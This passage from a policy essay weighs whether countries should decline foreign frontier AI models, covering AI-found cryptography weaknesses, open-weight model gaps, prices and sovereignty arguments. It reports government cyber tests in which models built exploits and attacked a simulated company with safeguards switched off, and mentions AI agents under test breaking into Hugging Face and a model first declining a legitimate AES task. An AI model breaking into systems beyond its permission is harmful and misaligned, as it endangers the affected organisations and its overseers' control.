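Earlier AI could not have done this, since Anthropic reports that a year before, models could not break even the most basic ciphers. It is less certain that human experts could not have done it. Reviewers had two years, but they also had other candidates to examine, and nobody is known to have spent $100,000 on people to attack HAWK alone. Human researchers had also broken a rival design, SIKE, late in an earlier NIST competition. However, HAWK's designers included researchers at the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science and at Leiden University, which describes the case in *AI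 helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). If any country had the right experts, it was the Netherlands. HAWK therefore probably passes the test, even for a country that is strong in the field.

A country would still need cryptographers to use such a model. In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the world's most widely used cipher of its type. The model at first declined to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on the existing attacks. It then took a week to produce the result, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

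### Who learned about the December findings first

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unlike HAWK, which was only a proposal, this cryptography is already in use. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are now moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years.

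The test is harder to apply here, because the companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. Academics normally study widely used cryptography for years, so ordinary expert labour had probably failed to find these weaknesses. They are new to the public, but some government may already have known about them, because intelligence agencies employ many mathematicians and do not publish what they find. British government mathematicians, for example, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the public learned of it only in 1997.

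The order in which people learned of the findings matters most for sovereignty. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that there had been discoveries and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the new standards faster. The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and he said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

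Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and has its own well-regarded AI testing institute. It still depended on Washington to tell it about a weakness that may affect British systems, and to decide how much of that information it could repeat. The public does not know which other governments received a briefing. A country that received none has only the public statements, so it cannot work out which of its systems are exposed or which to replace first.

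However, this is often a misleading argument for buying access to frontier models. The models that made the discoveries were unreleased, so a government that subscribed to every available product would have been no better informed than one that subscribed to none. Both companies are also strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, so a foreign agency looking for the same weaknesses with a commercial model might be refused. The country where the laboratories are based has the lead, and customers abroad share in it only if that country's government lets them.

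Secrecy may still be the right policy, because if the companies had published their methods, criminals and hostile states could have used them before anyone had time to change their systems. A dependent state can accept that reasoning and still want a promise of early warning.

### Mathematics and programming

The clearest example of AI succeeding where experts had failed is in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they can give infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The problem had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so people everywhere had the opportunity and a reason to solve it.

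The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, human experts contributed more to the solution than the 88-hour figure suggests. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof of blow-up without any outside force, but they too relied heavily on AI.

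A country without access to the model loses little from this result, because the proof is public and has no immediate practical use. It loses more if its mathematicians cannot use such a model on their own questions. Some of this work can be done without many agents or a secret model. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5, a model on general sale, had resolved the Jacobian Conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939. Mathematicians in a country that had blocked Fable 5 could not have used it to do the same.

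In 2026, Microsoft's GitHub used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. The job took about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer thought the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

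By that estimate, ordinary programmers could have done the rewrite, so AI just made it faster, but that was still valuable. Suppose a team of eight would have needed eighteen months, at $150,000 per person per year. Their wages alone would have come to $1.8 million, fifteen times the AI bill, though GitHub had to pay its own engineers on top of that bill.

A speed-up of this size can make new projects possible where programmers are scarce. Some tax and pension systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and the people who understand them are retiring. A government that could not hire a large enough team to rewrite such a system might manage it with a few good engineers and a frontier model. It would need to test the new system very carefully, because an error could stop pension payments.

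### When a discovery made abroad still helps

A country can benefit from discoveries made with a model it doesn't own or even use. How much it benefits depends on the kind of discovery.

| Discovery | How a country without the model benefits | What limits the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in widely used software | It installs the fix | The fix may come late, or never for old versions |
| Weakness in a proposed standard | It avoids the standard | Someone abroad chooses which proposals to examine |
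| Weakness in cryptography already in use | It moves to a safer standard | It cannot judge its own exposure while the details are secret |
| Mathematical proof | It reads the proof | Its own researchers' questions may go unanswered |
| Flaw in its own private systems | It usually doesn't | Nobody abroad has permission or reason to look |

Of the benefits of frontier models, software fixes most easily reach countries without access to the models. Anthropic's public list of flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, a system from the University of Oslo that health ministries in dozens of poorer countries use to collect health data. Those ministries can install a fix from the maintainers without access to Mythos. Open-source developers can also ask Anthropic for free, regular scans by its strongest models, so a government could encourage the projects it relies on to sign up.

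Cryptographic repairs can spread the same way. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices and services update automatically will get it without doing anything. After the HAWK result, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI had become good at codebreaking at an ideal time, since the world is already replacing its old algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Phones and browsers are more likely to get such updates than a power station's control equipment, which may run for decades without anyone changing its software.

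The benefit also depends on which designs a foreign company decides to study. Mythos Preview found a practical attack on a version of LEA, a cipher designed in South Korea, that was reduced from 24 rounds to 13. The full cipher remains secure against this attack, but a country with its own national cipher has good reason to want such tests done at home before a foreign company or intelligence service does them.

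A country without a capable model loses most in securing its private systems. AISI describes a test in which a frontier model found a hidden weakness in the set-up of a private system for under £150. An attacker would have had to combine five steps to exploit it, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. No foreign discovery programme would have found the weakness, because it existed only in that system. Most ministries' networks have similar old connections and forgotten permissions that no outsider knows about, and a determined attacker with a good model can search those networks whether or not the ministry has a good model of its own.

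## Can cheaper models do the same work?

A cheaper model is good enough for most office work. On the hardest work in software, research and security, the best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones, and on some tasks this means they have almost no chance of success where the closed models have a good one. Whether a country can manage with a cheaper model depends on which jobs it needs done and what happens when the model makes a mistake.

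### Prices in late 2026

Developers sell access to their models by the token. They charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes, and the second rate is usually several times the first. These are list prices for a million tokens of output:

| Model | Weights | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | $40 |
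| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open | About $15 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 otherwise |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Open | $1.32 at peak hours, $0.66 otherwise |

Anthropic charges a fifth less for the new Fable than for its predecessor, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The top OpenAI price comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the lower one from an OpenAI rate card. The Kimi figure is an estimate from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which reports that the best open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30% as much.

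GPT-6 Sol is closed and American, yet it costs less than Kimi K3. A ministry that only wants to save money can therefore keep its American supplier, but one that also wants independence needs open weights.

Open-weight prices can also jump. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) concludes from DeepSeek's own documents that the company first listed V4-Pro at $3.48, then cut the price to $0.87 and made the discount permanent on 22 May. Less than three months later, the price rose to $3.96 at peak hours (Fortune, 2026). Mozilla calls this the first rise in an open developer's list price. Customers who dislike the increase can take the weights to another host, which Anthropic's customers can't do.

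Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a finished job, because some models write far more than others to reach an answer. Kimi K3, for instance, always reasons at length before replying and uses its highest setting by default, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides a better comparison, the cost per security task. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

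DeepSeek raised its prices after those tests. If the total cost had risen by the same proportion as the peak output price, V4-Pro would now cost about $1.27 per task, still a tenth of the price of Opus 4.5. But the institute counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. This favors the cheaper model because it excludes every task that model sometimes fails.

### How many months behind?

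Evaluators usually measure the delay by finding the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI does it with its own index. The British analysis and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only cyber skills, and Barry's also uses Epoch AI's data. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4.

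| Skills tested | Evaluator | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| General | Epoch AI, May | Average since January | 4 |
| General | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| General | CAISI, reported by ORF Middle East | DeepSeek V4 | 8 |
| Cyber | UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Cyber | Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI, September | Best open models | About 7 |

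Estimates of the gap vary partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to what a ministry would find with its own documents.

The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can buy. The laboratories' unreleased models, such as those behind the December cryptography findings, are further ahead.

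It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025, and its newer figure is smaller. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. UK AISI also warns that its result is little help in predicting whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

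### What three months can be worth

A delay in months doesn't tell a government what it would be missing. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out about two months before Kimi's weights. Anthropic has since replaced that model with Fable 5.2, and the company's scores for the two give some idea of what the latest few months added:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
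|---|---|---|
| Operating ordinary computer programs (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Hard academic questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6% | 74.2% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Real freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% |

Someone who mostly needs a model to click through forms would barely notice the change, but someone who wants to hand over whole projects would see more than twice as many succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 only on a general index, so it could do better or worse than Fable on any one of these tests. The pattern is probably similar, though, with the newest models gaining most on long jobs that their predecessors usually failed.

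Mozilla found the same unevenness when it compared Kimi K3 with that summer's American models. K3 led a contest in which developers voted on website code, and it came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks. On real software repairs, it scored 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6. Its largest deficit was 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Most of these scores come from the model developers' own tests.

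At least some open models also perform poorly on long documents. When testers hid several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro retrieved 41%. For a court or tax office searching a large case file, this result is more relevant than any general index.

The evaluator METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla also estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. So when the best closed model can manage twelve-hour tasks, the best open one can manage tasks of about seven hours, which is still longer than most office tasks.

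Anthropic advises customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5, rather than its strongest model, Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. On one of its own tests of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2.

### The joint tests of Kimi K3

The most useful government comparison is of Kimi K3, because the British and American institutes tested it together within a week of its release in July. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two kinds of attack.

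The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate stages such as crashing the program. The final stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on 20 on average. Counting the earlier stages, K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%.

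The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company that Mythos Preview had completed in the spring. Each model had ten attempts and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once, and the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results therefore compare what the models can do, not what customers get. When Fable 5.2's filters flag a question about hacking, Anthropic normally passes it to the older Opus 4.8. Security teams can apply for fuller access, but a foreign agency without Anthropic's approval would be comparing K3 with Opus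 4.8 for much of this work, and the gap between those two is presumably smaller.

The samples are also small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and no successes in 41 with a rate of up to 7%. The step counts are firmer evidence because they use all ten attempts. The simulated company had no defenders or alarms and was deliberately built with a way in.

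A newer result suggests that open models didn't stay at zero for long. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published in the source code but had not yet sent to users, which revealed the flaws. The task therefore differs from ExploitBench, though there too the model was given the flaw in advance. An ordinary criminal could now afford the kind of attack that July's best open model had failed to complete in Chrome.

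Defenders can use these models as well. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, and a provincial hospital without them probably couldn't do the same.

### A model's best and its usual performance

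Most benchmarks measure how often a model answers a question correctly on one try. A ministry also needs to know whether the model will answer correctly again when someone words the question differently.

Comparing models only by their best attempts can hide differences in reliability. Kimi K3 and the two strongest closed models each completed the simulated company attack at least once, but K3 failed nine times in ten, while the closed models failed three and four times in ten.

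Small differences in reliability grow over a long job. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 96% of the time will finish 44%. Over 50 steps, the figures fall to 36% and 13%. These figures are too pessimistic, because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but the calculation helps explain how two models can look the same in conversation and very different when working alone for hours.

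Reliability also depends on the material. Open models may lag further than usual at reasoning about images. Epoch AI asked models about 60 photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture and found that open models were about seven months behind, though the sample is narrow. An office that wants to process scanned forms or building plans should test a cheap model on those first.

### When a low price is a false economy

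Suppose a user repeats a task until the model succeeds. If the chance of success is p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, of which (1 − p)/p are failures. Each attempt has a price, and each failure has a further cost, such as the time someone spends finding the mistake. The expected cost of one success is therefore:

(price + (1 − p) × cost of a failure) ÷ p

Suppose an expensive model costs $50 per attempt and a cheap one costs $3.48, roughly the price of a million output tokens from Fable 5 and from DeepSeek V4-Pro at its original list price. Suppose also that the expensive model succeeds 65% of the time and the cheap one 10%, as in the simulated company attack. If failures add no cost beyond the attempt itself, a success costs $77 with the expensive model and $35 with the cheap one. But the cheap model fails nine times for every success, while the expensive one fails about once for every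 two successes. The cost per success is equal when each failure adds $4.98, and above that the expensive model is cheaper.

That is very little. If a clerk's time costs $40 an hour, $5 pays for seven and a half minutes of checking. For easier work the answer changes completely:

| Cheap model succeeds | Expensive model succeeds | The cheap model wins if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | $5 |
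| 30% | 65% | $36 |
| 95% | 98% | $1,470 |

The last row is closer to most office work, such as summarising letters or drafting replies. For this work, a ministry should choose the cheap model unless a mistake would be very expensive, as it could be in a medical prescription or a pension calculation. The middle row shows how sensitive the result is to the success rate. Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a 10% success rate from a 30% one, so a buyer needs more trials than the government testers ran on Kimi K3 before trusting a calculation like this.

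The formula also applies only if somebody can recognise a failure. Attackers often can without paying anyone, because a program either breaks into the machine or it doesn't. They can let a cheap model fail nine times and keep the tenth result, as long as nobody notices the attempts. Defenders usually have to pay a person to check whether a reported flaw is real, and false reports already overwhelm many of the people who maintain open-source software. Cheap, unreliable models therefore suit attack better than defence, which is a problem for a country that plans to defend itself with them.

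When p is zero, the formula has no answer, because no number of attempts produces a success. Even free access to Kimi K3 would not have helped anyone who needed it to complete those 41 attacks. In practice, the user can then pay for the better model, hire experts, or wait for the next open release.

### Businesses already use both

Many American companies are choosing Chinese models even though they have better access to American ones than anyone else. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in a report published in November, according to The Record. They attributed the trend to low prices, easy customisation and good results.

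Use of open models has grown quickly. Mozilla reports that Google had received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. That month, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are price-conscious, so these figures overstate open models' share of the whole market. They still show a real change from January 2025, when, according to Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation but nobody used it for economically valuable work.

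ORF Middle East draws the strongest conclusion from this trend. It argues that open models only have to be good enough for most business work, not as good as closed models, and that once they are, companies choose on price. It says the Chinese models have already reached that point. The think tank doesn't directly measure whether they are good enough, but Mozilla's survey gives its claim some support. Among about 1,400 developers, only 17% named poor performance as a major challenge with open models, fewer than named computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) or maintenance (24%).

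But in the same survey, half of the developers used both open and closed models, compared with 29% who used only open ones, so businesses are mostly adding the cheap models to the expensive ones. Projects built on open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames the lack of good tools around the models, not the models themselves, and its figures fit that explanation. However, Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and a lack of tools could still make a ministry's project fail even if the model was good enough.

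A country can't directly copy the companies' decision, because a company that uses both kinds of model can send a job to Claude if Kimi fails at it. A state that has declined the frontier models has no fallback for the jobs that cheaper models can't do. Stanford FSI expects that even countries whose goals "good enough" AI can meet may want frontier access for a few specialised purposes.

### What it takes to run one at home

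The weights of a large open model are free, but users still have to pay for the machines to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot trained it so that each parameter takes only four bits, or half a byte, of memory. The weights alone therefore fill 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Moonshot advises using 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. The extra chips hold users' texts, which can be up to a million tokens long, and keep answers fast when many people use the model at once. Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* describes the requirement as a current rack of AI chips and adds that the licence imposes few restrictions.

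Most governments can afford this hardware. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 64 chips cost $1.9 million, or about $480,000 a year if they last four years, before electricity, a building and engineers. But buying them may not save money. At $15 per million output tokens, an online service would provide 32 billion tokens for $480,000. To use that many, a ministry with 5,000 staff would need to average about 29,000 tokens per person every working day. People who ask a chatbot a few questions a day won't come close, though people who run agents easily could. The testers allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at the company attack. A ministry that buys its own chips for ordinary office use is mostly paying for control over its data and its supply.

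Smaller models cost less to run. In September, according to Mozilla, the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A regional hospital could use one of these smaller models for letters and records, and keep it as a backup if it normally uses a better one.

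Renting an open model from its developer protects a customer much less than downloading it. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* says the company plans to retire all its K2 models by the end of December 2026, and customers have to move to newer ones. Anyone who downloaded the K2 weights can keep using them.

### Who could stop the next release?

A country can use a downloaded model for as long as it has machines to run it, but the model's value comes partly from the expectation that a better one will be released in a few months. Whether that happens depends on the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open models, and on two governments.

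China's government has the legal power to restrict technology exports but has not used it on published weights. It might plausibly do so if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The Firefox result makes such an attack easier to imagine than it was a year ago. A company could also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Open weights attract users but let competitors sell the same model, and a developer that has just quadrupled a price may decide that the extra users are not worth the added competition.

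Kimi K3's release in July set off a dispute over whether the United States should restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. The case for restrictions is that safeguards on an open model are easy to remove and nobody can recall a copy. The case against is that defenders and American businesses use the models too, and a ban would not stop hostile users abroad from using them. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. The House chairs' proposals reopened part of the question in November.

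An American ban couldn't delete copies of a model held abroad, but it could affect many countries that rely on American companies to run the models. In April, for example, Alibaba arranged for the American company Fireworks AI to host one of its Qwen models. A ban would immediately cut off foreign customers of that service, though it wouldn't at first affect those who run the model on their own machines. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to put growing pressure on countries that adopt Chinese models widely, as they did over Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment. A country that needs American chips would find that pressure hard to ignore.

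On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which gives countries a serious alternative to Chinese models. Raschka estimates that Ergo is 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A country that lost access to Chinese models could use Ergo, which is about as capable as the best closed models were in June. That is more than good enough for most of the work described here, but too far behind for the security work. If American companies also stopped publishing weights, the delay would grow by about a month every month.

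## Does declining frontier models protect a country's sovereignty or weaken it?

Declining a foreign model removes its supplier's leverage over a government. It can also leave the country poorer or easier to attack, which gives other states leverage over it. Neither effect is large for routine office work. The decision is harder for cyber defence and for industries whose foreign rivals use better models, where declining could reduce a country's independence overall.

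### The argument for declining

Few people set out the whole argument for declining. Assembled from several writers, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A country that depends on a foreign model gives another state power over its domestic decisions.
2. That power is objectionable even if the other state never uses it.
3. Reliance deepens, because people lose the skills and the suppliers that would let them stop.
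4. Adequate substitutes exist.
5. The country should therefore decline the foreign model.

Vivek Raghavan warns against dependence on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He has a commercial interest in this argument because he co-founded Sarvam AI, which makes Indian models. The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan writes in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026) that India does not need to win the model race but must be "the country that cannot be switched off".

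In Europe, Martin Tisné proposes a new non-aligned movement in Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026). Its members would build open AI together, and its name comes from the countries that stayed out of both Cold War blocs. Tisné rejects the criticism that sovereignty holds back innovation, arguing that "getting locked in to vendor agreements you cannot control is not innovative". European companies make a more commercial case for sovereignty. In March 2025 dozens of them, including Airbus and the French cloud company OVHcloud, signed an open letter urging the European Commission to make public bodies buy more European technology.

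None of these people calls for a country to refuse frontier models outright. Tisné accepts foreign suppliers where replacing them would cost more than the risk they pose. An unnamed Indian official comes closest to calling for refusal, saying in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) that the government may ask critical departments to avoid non-Indian frontier models completely.

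The argument that declining frontier models weakens sovereignty comes mainly from Anton Leicht and the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank. In his foreword to the institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), Blair calls failing to use the best systems "one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today", arguing that countries without them will come to depend on countries that have them. The institute has received large donations from a foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents computing power to AI developers.

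The argument for declining frontier models is strongest for a country that has good substitutes today but will lose them if it comes to rely on a foreign model. A supplier has little power over a country that keeps good substitutes, because the country can leave. If a country has no substitutes, the supplier has a lot of power over it, but the country also gives up a lot by declining. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that reliance deepens over time.

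### Power over domestic decisions

*Synthetic Nonalignment*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer vizierprime, argues that AI might differ from other imports. A state that buys its turbines abroad may be unable to build its own, but its officials can still see and judge for themselves. When a finance ministry's analysis, a court's handling of evidence and a hospital's diagnoses all go through foreign models, the supplier influences what officials notice, and in the essay's words, "the provider's defaults become the state's priors". States have long relied on foreign credit ratings and intelligence too, but a model affects many parts of government at once, and its supplier can change it remotely after the state has signed the contract.

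Suppose a benefits office uses a foreign company's model to choose which 5% of claims its staff check for fraud. A new version that ranks claims differently would change which families are investigated, even though no minister decided on the change. A domestic company could cause the same problem, but the country's own parliament and courts could deal with it. The danger is much smaller when a model only translates letters or drafts replies that an official reads before sending.

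The Tony Blair Institute answers that dependence does not automatically make a country worse off. It distinguishes "maker" dependence, in which a government negotiates terms and helps develop the system, from "taker" dependence, in which it adopts a finished product that it cannot inspect or alter. This is a fair reply for a large country, but a small one may have too little bargaining power to get anything except a supplier's standard contract.

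Declining a model removes only one of the ways a producer state can apply pressure. A country that stops using American AI may still need American chips, cloud services and access to dollar payments. vizierprime concedes that no exit clause covers the hardware.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known defence of the second premise. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if they live under a master, even one who never interferes with them. A slave with a kind owner can do much as he likes, but only while the owner stays kind. Pettit calls living without a master "freedom as non-domination". On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) extends the idea to states, which can be dominated by other states,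 multinational companies or international bodies.

Washington made no demand of its allies when it cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. On this view, the cutoff is still a problem because one department could impose it without their consent and without having to answer to them. vizierprime reaches a similar position without citing Pettit.

However, Pettit's principle doesn't settle whether a country should decline frontier models. It objects to power that the weaker party cannot check, so a treaty with an independent tribunal could meet the objection while the country kept using the models, though nobody offers one at present. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, by consensusdrift, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told governments in February that they could gain sovereignty by adopting the American technology stack. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still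 unavailable, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap that would leave countries with small copies of last year's technology. Neither official explained what assurance a partner has that the United States will not withdraw the technology.

Declining frontier models can also expose a country to domination. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI will lack the economic and military power to resist anyone, leaving them "subject to the whims and wishes of the powerful". If he is right, people who want to protect their country from domination should want it to have the models.

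One way to compare the two risks is to ask how hard it would be to stop using the foreign model. The political theorist Frank Lovett treats the difficulty of leaving as part of what makes one party dependent on another, and so open to domination. A ministry that would need two years to replace its model is in a much weaker position than one that could do so in a week and so has little to fear from the supplier. This is true even if the supplier behaves perfectly.

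### Does reliance deepen?

People can lose skills when they hand work to a machine. In 2025, researchers reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the same doctors then worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, part of the Indian finance ministry's Economic Survey, cites two other studies and concludes that dependence on AI contributes to "cognitive atrophy". That conclusion is too strong, because neither study could establish a lasting loss. In one, 54 people wrote essays, and in the other, 319 office workers described their own habits.

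This evidence supports caution about all AI, whether foreign or domestic. The Polish doctors were using a specialised image-recognition system, the kind of small model that advocates of declining frontier models recommend. A tax inspector who stops checking calculations will lose the skill just as quickly with a domestic model as with Claude.

Losing alternatives is a better reason to worry about foreign models in particular. If every ministry buys from abroad, domestic suppliers lose the customers who would have kept them in business. Staff also build their work around how one product works and the file formats it uses. The head of France's cybersecurity agency thought that the French-run clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology could operate for perhaps six to twelve months without American updates, vizierprime reports.

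vizierprime adds that this period shortens as the frontier pulls away, because the fallback gets worse by comparison. So far, the evidence does not bear this out. Open-weight models have stayed a matter of months behind the best closed ones since 2025. The French estimate also concerns cloud software, which needs regular security repairs in a way that a downloaded model does not.

Leicht concedes that countries adopting frontier models must pay handsomely for access and accept "deeply entrenched technological dependence", along with a degree of geopolitical submission. vizierprime objects that Leicht treats these as conditions a country accepts only once, whereas the dependence that matters "keeps rewriting its own terms" after adoption.

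Recent events give this rejoinder some support. For example, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode existing agreements. But terms can also improve, as they did after large customers objected to that rule. Suppliers listen to customers as long as those customers can switch, so a country that has committed to one supplier for ten years has given up that influence.

The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms for access to American AI. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, the two firms signed an agreement, developed with both governments, to meet American standards on export controls, data protection and customer vetting. vizierprime describes the resulting dependence as conditional rather than reversible. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the Emirates also accepted limits on working with China in return for American computing power. Access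 therefore required the country to give up some of its freedom to choose its partners.

Countries that wait may also get worse terms later. Developers now compete for government contracts, but Leicht worries in *The Delhi Gap* that once computing power runs short, latecomers may have to take whatever they are offered. He proposes that countries offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. He argues that the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. The guarantee is weaker than he suggests, because an order like the one in June blocks users, so a data centre in Norway could go on serving Americans while Norwegians lost access. Norway would then have to rely on its ability to cut off the data centre's electricity.

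Leicht became more doubtful after June. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he concludes that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI" because Washington makes decisions so erratically. He still thinks negotiating for access is the best option for most countries.

### Would the economy fall behind?

The last premise, that adequate substitutes exist, holds for most office work but not for the hardest technical jobs. Tisné argues that models are turning into commodities and that most public uses depend more on the product built around the model than on the model itself. Leicht disagrees, and in an earlier essay on importing AI he says second-best models would hurt a country's economy, its government's capacity and its security.

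He claims AI will make economic competition so tight that small differences between models decide which firms survive. He points to high-frequency trading, where companies spend heavily to trade microseconds sooner.

How much output a country loses to a delay depends on whether the delay stays the same length. If AI raises output by 5% a year and a country stays four months behind, its output is always about 1.6% lower than it would have been. At 20% growth, the loss is about 6%. But if declining frontier models slows growth from 5% a year to 3%, the country is 17% poorer after ten years than it would have been, and 32% poorer after twenty. These figures favor Leicht's argument, because they assume that output depends entirely on the quality of the model.

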